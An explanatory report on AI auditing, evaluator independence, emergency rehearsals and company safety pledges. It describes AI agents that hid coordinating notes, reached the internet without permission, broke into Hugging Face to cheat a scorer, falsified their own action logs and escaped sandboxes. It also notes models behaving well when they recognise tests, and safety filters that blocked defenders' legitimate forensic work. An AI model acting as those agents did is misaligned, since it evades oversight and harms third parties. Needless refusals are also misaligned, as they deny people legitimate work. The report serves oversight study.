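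| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What the auditors could catch | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Some honest mistakes, mostly about one system | Possible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, safety documents, computing records and staff in several departments | More mistakes, including in how the company works, though probably not fraud | Expected by mid-2026 |
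| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any area of concern | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, computing hardware and governance | Active attempts to deceive the auditors | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. SecureBio's four days with Astra is less than the few weeks typical of AAL-1. METR's team at Anthropic has much of the access that AAL-2 requires, but to conduct an audit it would also need a standard to check the company against and a duty to cover all the main risks, including theft of the model.

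Companies can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for management systems published in December 2023. It requires a company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside certification body reads the company's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The standard doesn't list dangerous capabilities or set a minimum score on any test.

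Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. In 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes. Certification doesn't rule out such failures, because assessors look for a working process, and a company with one can still misconfigure a test. Evidence of a process is useful to a customer choosing between two suppliers of customer-service software, but close to irrelevant to someone worried about epidemics.

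Before anyone can test against a broad standard like this, somebody has to decide what counts as evidence. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June to do that. Fagioli reports in *Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI Back Linux Foundation's Appia AI Standards Initiative* that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Arm, Mastercard and Siemens are among the companies that joined. Appia plans one layer of specifications for requirements and guidance and another for assessment. If a standard tells a company to "manage the risk of misuse", Appia's specifications would have to turn that into something an assessor can check, such as which attacks the company must try and which records it must keep.

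Appia also promises "evidence pass-through". Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifcations for AI* explains that once a supplier shows that its component conforms, its customers can reuse the evidence and assess only their own part. A bank wouldn't have to repeat a model developer's tests, which would save a great deal of work. But Brundage and colleagues warn that safe components don't necessarily make a safe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may behave differently once the bank connects it to its payment system, so the bank would need to test the two together even if the evidence for the model is good. Appia's usefulness will depend on whether its assessors require this test, and the companies that would have to pay for it are among those writing the rules.

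### Who pays the evaluator

Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Accenture's position at Anthropic is too similar, because Anthropic pays for the evaluation and the two companies already run a joint business group that promotes Claude to large firms. An open letter by evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the lab, and to have broad access, control of their own findings and protection from retaliation.

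Evaluators disagree about whether taking payment from AI companies is itself a problem. METR takes no fees from them for its evaluations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It still discloses that free use of companies' products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on the results. That rule prevents the most direct kind of bribe, but a developer can still decline to pay again, as a donor to Partnership on AI can.

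A better remedy would be a common pool that developers could pay into, with a body they don't control assigning an evaluator to each model. The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants worked roughly like this. Brundage and colleagues suggest compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between labs and audit firms. They also want a body that oversees auditors and has the power to revoke their accreditation, like the board that oversees accountants in the United States.

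Evaluators can depend on others for more than money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) asks who designs the test, who controls the computers and the access to the model, and who can publish or repeat the work afterwards. It applies these questions to Kenya's part in a joint international test of AI agents. Kenya got access through the exercise, and the public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether it could continue. A government institute with access on those terms would still depend on others, even if it were well funded.

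### Models that recognise the test

Test results also depend on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 scenarios in which a model could sabotage its task, and it never does. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3%. But if the model recognised 800 of the scenarios as tests and behaved well for that reason, only 200 are informative, and the limit rises to 1.5%. If it recognised all of them, the evaluators have learned nothing about how it behaves when it thinks it is unobserved. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that think they are unobserved.

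Poor test design makes this worse. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. As a control, evaluators could run the same scenario with and without the clues that reveal it is a test and compare the results. They can also look at records of real use. Apollo Research is assessing four claims at OpenAI, one of which is that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal work. It can examine that claim only because it has the company's logs. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals beyond the task. Evaluators will have to collect such evidence again for each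 new generation of models.

### Too few people

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, estimates that the world has a few dozen evaluation organisations. Six people at Anthropic are a small part of what would be needed. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

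Some remedies for evaluators' dependence on the labs would worsen the shortage of evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right skills will probably have crossed paths with the labs. A long waiting period would exclude many of them. The labs have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but further reduce the number of available evaluators. Disclosure and short waiting periods are probably the most the field can sustain for now, with stricter rules as it grows.

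Training more evaluators would help, but they would need training material, such as the best-practice document for third-party evaluators that the network of government AI institutes published in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). The network's ten members include Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation with specialist endorsements, so that a small firm with expertise only in biology could work under a lead auditor. They also suggest that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing contracts. Steady demand matters to firms deciding whether to hire, but current demand consists largely of short pilots that a few labs can decline to renew.

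## Rehearsing and preparing for AI emergencies

Tests and audits make accidents less likely, but they can miss a model's dangerous abilities. Preparedness means getting ready to limit the damage from accidents that prevention doesn't stop. Its five parts are detecting the event, deciding who acts, containing it, informing the people it affects, and learning from it afterwards. For biological risks, a developer might train its model to refuse questions about pathogens as prevention, and prepare by finding out which health official to phone outside office hours and checking that the number works.

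A company can be good at one part of emergency response and bad at the next. For example, an engineer may spot a problem within minutes when nobody on shift has the authority to stop the model. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in May 2026 that developers with playbooks, tested escalation procedures and existing contacts outside the company are better placed than those that build them under pressure. It also advised institutions to reuse the staff and routines they already have for other emergencies.

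### A tabletop exercise, step by step

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through the decisions they would make in an invented emergency. For example, a government might rehearse a case in which a chatbot helps someone grow a pathogen. The organisers first decide what they want to find out, such as whether a developer can reach the health authorities at a weekend. Then they write a scenario and keep its later stages secret from the participants.

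Next the organisers assign roles. The players might include the developer's on-call engineer and its lawyer, a health official, a police officer and someone from a rival developer. It helps if people play their real-life roles, because the organisers want to know what these particular people would do.

The scenario opens at nine on a Saturday morning, when monitoring software flags a user who has been getting round the model's refusals for three weeks. The engineer has to choose between closing the account, which would alert the user, and leaving it open while the police investigate. Twenty minutes later the facilitator hands out new information, called an "inject", showing that the same trick works on the rival's model. The lawyer has to say whether the company may warn the rival. Then a hospital reports two patients with an unusual illness, which may be a coincidence. The health official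 wants the user's name, but the lawyer wants a court order first. Finally a journalist phones and says the story will run in an hour.

Afterwards the participants go back over each decision and record what got in the way, so that people who weren't there can learn from the exercise too. Perhaps the engineer couldn't close an account without a manager's approval, or the official didn't know that the company kept logs for only 30 days. Someone takes responsibility for fixing each problem by a certain date, and the organisers run a second exercise to check whether the problems have been fixed.

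### Three sets of rehearsals

In June 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with AI companies on an AI security incident. More than 50 people from agencies and companies spent four hours working through an invented incident involving an AI system, and a second exercise followed that September. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to learn what information about AI incidents government and companies could usefully share, and how they should work together during one.

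CISA used the results to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies can voluntarily report AI security incidents to the agency and what it will do with the information. This is the most concrete product of the rehearsals described here. The commentator josephtlucas, in *Thoughts*, praised the first exercise but thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem and wanted organisers to ask what specific difficulty each participant needed help with. CISA has been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force, so the officials who rehearsed may not be the ones who respond to a real emergency.

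Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about the race to build advanced AI, in which players run governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Racing between players repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The facilitators believe the game helped players understand how complicated AI governance is. It is much harder to tell whether it changed any decisions the players later made at work.

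The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its scenario *AI 2027*, and used them to help work out how governments and companies might react at each step. If other organisers use the scenario as a script and their players behave as it predicts, that is hardly independent confirmation.

All of this is weak evidence about what people would do in a real emergency. Players risk nothing by shutting down an imaginary product, whereas a real manager might lose customers or their job. The organisers' rules also shape the outcome. If the rules make racing dangerous, racing will repeatedly end badly, so 43 games with the same designers are more like one repeated experiment than 43 separate observations. And when an American official plays the Chinese government, the result mostly shows how American officials think it would behave.

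The largest difference between an exercise and a real emergency may be that players know they are in an emergency, while real staff see an ambiguous alert among many others. Exercises are better at finding facts about an organisation, such as that two departments each believe the other can shut down a model, because these hold however artificial the scenario was.

### Early access for defenders

Developers can also prepare by helping other organisations secure their software. Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds software weaknesses, so some developers let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before releasing it widely. The best-known programme is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give about 50 partners access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview.

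According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity weaknesses by 22 May. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 weaknesses in its Firefox browser, ten times as many as an earlier Claude model found in a previous version.

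Finding weaknesses proved easier than fixing them, and Anthropic says progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them. Much of the world's software is open-source, and often a few volunteers maintain it. According to Anthropic's figures in a report reposted on longform.social, the company had reported 530 serious bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier found it odd that almost none of the weaknesses had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

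The patch rate was low partly because the figures were only about a month old at that point. A few months later Anthropic claimed 421 fixes. But when the security company VulnCheck checked the project's public ledger after five months, it couldn't reconcile the entries with that total or with each other. One list had 82 weaknesses with a number in the standard public catalogue, and another had 70. Many fixes never get a catalogue number, so the claim may still be true, but outsiders can't confirm it from the ledger. VulnCheck still considers AI tools like Claude very valuable for finding weaknesses.

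Another objection is that the developer chooses who gets protected. Anthropic picked the first 50 partners and then about 150 more in over 15 countries, focusing on power, water, health care and communications, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Somebody has to choose, since giving everyone access would be the same as releasing the model. The benefits also reach non-partners, because a fix to Firefox protects everyone who updates it. But an organisation that runs its own specialised software doesn't benefit from patches to other organisations' software, and it has no way to appeal if a developer turns it down. A developer also has a commercial reason to favour its customers.

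A public body could make the choice instead, perhaps with a rule that puts first the operators whose failure would hurt the most people. It would need to understand the model well enough to judge how long the head start should last. A developer also can't stop others from shortening the head start by releasing a model of similar ability.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, and also decides who may use its models without the usual cyber restrictions. OpenAI gave Hugging Face that kind of access only after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

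### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in tested all five parts of preparedness at two companies. OpenAI was evaluating how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report, is the source for the 27 June alert.

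| Date in 2026 | What happened | Part of preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on a shared OpenAI system | Detection |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the notes and sees agents reaching the internet without permission | Detection |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | Decision |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity knocks out the shared system; OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts the evaluations | Containment |
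| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has stopped an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin | Containment, informing |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to find agents in its own network, and it connects them to Hugging Face | Detection |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | Informing |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | Learning |

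The first note dates from the day the Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI belongs, published its advice on tested escalation procedures. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. One of its teams knew in late May that agents were passing notes to one another, but the people who led the response on 5 July didn't understand that this was happening or what it meant. They treated the outage as a security fault in one system. Rebuilding the system accidentally erased the notes, and within days the agents had set up a new place to leave them.

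OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring knowing what happened.

OpenAI has now written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI had applied that rule to the alert of 27 June, it might have stopped the agents two weeks before the attack. But the rule depends on staff grading alerts correctly, and tired staff who don't want to halt an expensive experiment can grade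 a severe alert as minor. OpenAI could find out whether they do by sending responders a realistic false alarm without warning. This would avoid the main weakness of tabletop exercises, which is that participants know they are in one.

Hugging Face did better with less information. The intrusion spread over a weekend and was detected by the company's own AI-assisted monitoring. Before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face closed the route in, rebuilt the affected machines, told the police, and advised users to replace their access tokens. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also describes a problem it hadn't planned for. When staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model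 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours. It recommends that other organisations choose and check such a model before they need one. This advice is easy to follow, and a tabletop exercise would probably reveal which organisations hadn't followed it.

OpenAI promptly told Hugging Face and the public once it recognised that its own agents were responsible. But for four days after Hugging Face's announcement, Hugging Face was searching for the attacker while OpenAI hadn't yet made the connection. Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also got into software run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

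### Who investigated, and what they left out

OpenAI let two METR staff members and one Redwood Research employee investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. They set out to cheat the automatic scorer, and went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. Some recognised that this was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. According to OpenAI's own account, others refused.

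The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent succeeded at least once, though only in small trials. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, adds in a shorter post of the same title that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Emergency teams reconstruct events from such records, so they will still have to keep copies that agents can't reach.

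As usual, METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in reached, how OpenAI investigated and whether its planned fixes would help. The investigators could therefore say almost nothing about the missed alerts, although they could say a great deal about the agents they were investigating. OpenAI's account of its response is based on its own investigation, which outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped check.

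METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace the causes of such behaviour and judge whether the developer's fixes address them, according to The Decoder. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests shorter early ones to establish the basic facts. Air crash investigators work in a similar way, but they can demand evidence. State attorneys general can too. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked the company to preserve documents. Their job is to determine whether someone broke the law, which only partly overlaps with finding out how to respond better next time.

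The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, came out on 27 July, less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It couldn't include facts that OpenAI published a month later, but companies already running AI agents needed advice sooner.

### Gaps in national readiness

Some of these failures would not have surprised the 36 experts who met in London on 4 December 2025 for a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the law. They came from 12 countries and included people from governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers, the OECD and UNESCO. The Future Society, the non-profit that convened them, published the results as *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. The findings are ideas that gathered notable support in discussion, and the participants did not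 vote on them.

One finding was that "response capacity exists on paper only". Many organisations have plans for AI incidents that they have never tested, and staff may have forgotten their training or learned procedures that newer models have made obsolete. In aviation and nuclear power, emergency exercises are compulsory and routine. The participants also warned that dangerous behaviour often appears first inside AI companies, before public release, where outside documentation rules don't apply. OpenAI's agents were running internally, at that pre-release stage, seven months later.

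Governments often learn of incidents late, from journalists, social media or lawsuits. Investigators then frequently can't establish which system was involved, how its owner had modified it or where else it is running. Contracts may bar the model's developer and the company using it from seeing each other's data, so neither can trace the fault. Government safety institutes understand the models, but they depend on companies' voluntary co-operation and can't easily police those companies, while regulators have legal powers but too few technical staff.

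The Future Society recommends that legislators require response and recovery plans before companies deploy high-risk systems. It also wants governments to set up emergency powers in advance, specifying when they can be used and naming who is in charge. Regulators would run exercises with several organisations, and companies would install automatic "circuit breakers" that halt a system when it crosses a set limit, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works similarly but is slower and depends on people.

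Participants disagreed about how much to require before harm occurs. Some argued that companies should have to anticipate plausible incidents, because certain harms spread quickly and can't be undone. Others replied that such duties are burdensome and speculative, and that opponents will attack them as overreach. The two sides should find it fairly easy to agree on exercises, since these prohibit nothing and CISA's first one took an afternoon. Exercises should include the hospitals and banks that depend on the models, because a regulator that practises switching off a model with only its developer won't find out what else stops working.

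## Whether companies keep voluntary promises

OpenAI had a written plan for safety incidents before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but its staff let the evaluation continue after a security alert two weeks before the break-in. A promise to be careful is easy to keep until keeping it means stopping something valuable. Whether the company then keeps it depends partly on its managers' principles and partly on a commercial calculation.

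### The compliance calculation

A company that cares only about money keeps a promise when

$$p \times F > C$$

Here *p* is the chance that somebody discovers a breach, *F* is what the company would then lose in customers, staff and lawsuits, and *C* is the cost of keeping the promise.

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer has promised to let outside biologists test whether each new model could help someone misuse pathogens before the model is released. Waiting a month for the tests costs the company $60 million in sales, and it would lose $200 million if the public learned that it had skipped them. If only the developer reports on its testing, the chance of discovery is 10%. The expected loss from skipping the tests is then $20 million, which is less than the $60 million cost of waiting, so the developer does better financially by skipping them. If outside evaluators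 work in the building and the chance of discovery rises to 50%, the expected loss is $100 million, so the developer does better financially by waiting for the tests.

Then a rival launches an untested model. Waiting now sends customers to the rival, so the cost of the delay rises to $150 million. Being caught would also cost less, say $120 million, because journalists care less about a lapse that the whole industry shares.

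| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance of discovery | Expected loss from a breach | Cost of waiting | Does the developer wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reports on itself, and the rival tests | 10% | $20 million | $60 million | No |
| Evaluators are in the building, and the rival tests | 50% | $100 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Evaluators are in the building, and the rival doesn't test | 50% | $60 million | $150 million | No |
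| Discovery is certain, and the rival doesn't test | 100% | $120 million | $150 million | No |

Evaluators help because with them the developer runs the tests if its rival does, whereas without them it skips the tests whatever the rival does. Both can therefore keep the promise if each expects the other to. But no amount of inspection makes the developer test once the rival has stopped.

Developers have asked for that kind of assurance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other. Both required that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms, and neither offered to stop first.

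The formula leaves out any reward for keeping a promise, which in the example would have to exceed $40 million to make a self-reporting developer wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but he also believes in a "race to the top". He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some recruits name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, so companies will probably do worst on the promises that outsiders find hardest to check.

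### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who find flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made content, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

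*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies. A company got credit only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked; leaks and news reports did not count.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

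Outsiders can't see how a company guards its weights, so this is roughly what the calculation predicts. But a careful company also has good reason not to describe its security in public, and some of the zeros went to firms that largely don't develop models, so the promise made little sense for them. The 17% therefore combines broken promises, undisclosed security practices and poor drafting, and Wang and colleagues had no way to separate them.

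Other promises, such as empowering "trust and safety teams", were so vague that a company could hardly fail to keep them. The text that the first seven companies signed also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4 had arguably promised nothing about its own products. The September 2023 version applied instead to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

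A high score doesn't prove that the promise changed what the company did. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 for dangers before launching it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do such testing. The White House had set up no monitoring of the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each one, in part to show what they would not have done otherwise.

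### The Seoul commitments

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in May 2024, signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai), still hadn't published one by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. This was the easiest promise to keep and to check, but companies risked little by breaking it because no one at Seoul had the job of penalising late signatories.

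The other 12 companies kept the letter of the promise, but SaferAI's researchers gave their frameworks a median score of 18%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that much of the wording is too vague for a reader to tell whether the company has done what it said.

The most demanding Seoul promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company couldn't keep the risks below thresholds it had set. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) sets out three ways for an outsider to check such promises. A reviewer can grade each commitment as written, which leaves a lot to interpretation. The company can instead translate its commitments into specific controls, or into a scale of how mature its processes are. For example, "we will protect our weights" could become a rule that only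 named employees may copy them and that software logs every copy, so that a reviewer can ask for the log.

### What companies disclose

Partnership on AI has tracked the narrower question of whether developers tell the public what happens after they release a model. Its *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, written with input from more than 30 people and groups in industry, academia and civil society, defined four good practices. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) then examined how 13 providers followed them, using more than 150 documents. The researchers divided the practices into 19 processes, according to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

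| Practice | Progress by the leading providers | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about how people use the models | Significant | Limited in one summary, moderate in another |
| Enable and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and violations of company policies | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The public now knows more about who uses AI and for what, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers publish figures on child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown, probably largely because American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. Partnership on AI's ratings deserve some caution because it gets about half its revenue from companies, and several of the 13 providers are its partners.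 It also rated the providers as two groups, so no company received an individual grade.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their products. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

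Part of the fall comes from changes to the test, because the team rewrote many of the questions for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But the added companies don't explain why Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. These six companies fell by an average of 15.5 points, nearly as much as the overall average did. Some of the decline is real, because companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

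Scores rose in 2024, when the researchers asked each company to submit a report. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, so many of them evidently had the answers and needed only a direct request and the prospect of a public ranking. But a low ranking is a weak penalty. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index all finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid ranking very low but have no incentive to rank high.

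### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is the broadest. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four got a lower grade, three kept the same grade and only Meta improved.

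These grades measure more than compliance. The indicators include whether a company endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised, and whether it answered the institute's survey. Reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked, so the index can't show which promises a company broke. It is better evidence of trends, since most of the questions recur from one edition to the next.

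All these scorers depend on what companies choose to publish. A company can score zero on a promise it keeps but doesn't document publicly, or get full marks for describing a procedure its staff ignore. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

People with inside access can find problems that public documents don't reveal. METR and Redwood Research reported in October 2026 that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

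### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, had committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

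Anthropic again cited the collective action problem. It argued that a developer that stopped alone would let those with the weakest protections set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that a company acting alone probably could not implement some of the old policy's strongest safeguards, and that the federal government had shown little interest in requiring them of everyone. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a public safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models.

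The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the change a "moving goalpost", recommended that Anthropic reverse it, and complained that such retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

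The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic made at Seoul, which had no exception for a company in a close race. A signatory takes less of a risk by rewriting its framework than by openly breaching it, because a rewrite leaves no breach of the framework for others to point to.

Announcing the change was better than quietly ignoring the pledge when the time came, since a government might otherwise have relied on a promise that Anthropic no longer intended to keep. The risk reports have also given outsiders something to dispute, as METR did when it publicly rejected the reasoning in one of them. But the critics have the stronger argument about the pledge itself. It was meant to bind Anthropic when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage is greatest in a close race. Anthropic still promises to pause, but only when pausing is easiest for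 it.

### Pauses that no law required

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back frontier training later in the year, though no law required it. OpenAI's pause followed the September incident in which a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They succeeded, found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed on 1 October.

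The pause evidently did some good, but OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to stop at the time. Its agents had attacked another company two months earlier, an attorney general had sent it a subpoena, and outside investigators were examining its logs. The delay was also short enough to do little commercial damage. By the beginning of December, thezvi's *AI #197* was calling OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. OpenAI alone decided when its defences were good enough, and it told the public on 23 October that training had restarted three weeks before.

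Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because no accident forced it. The company moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that Amodei ruled out a safety incident as the cause. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to security and alignment work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

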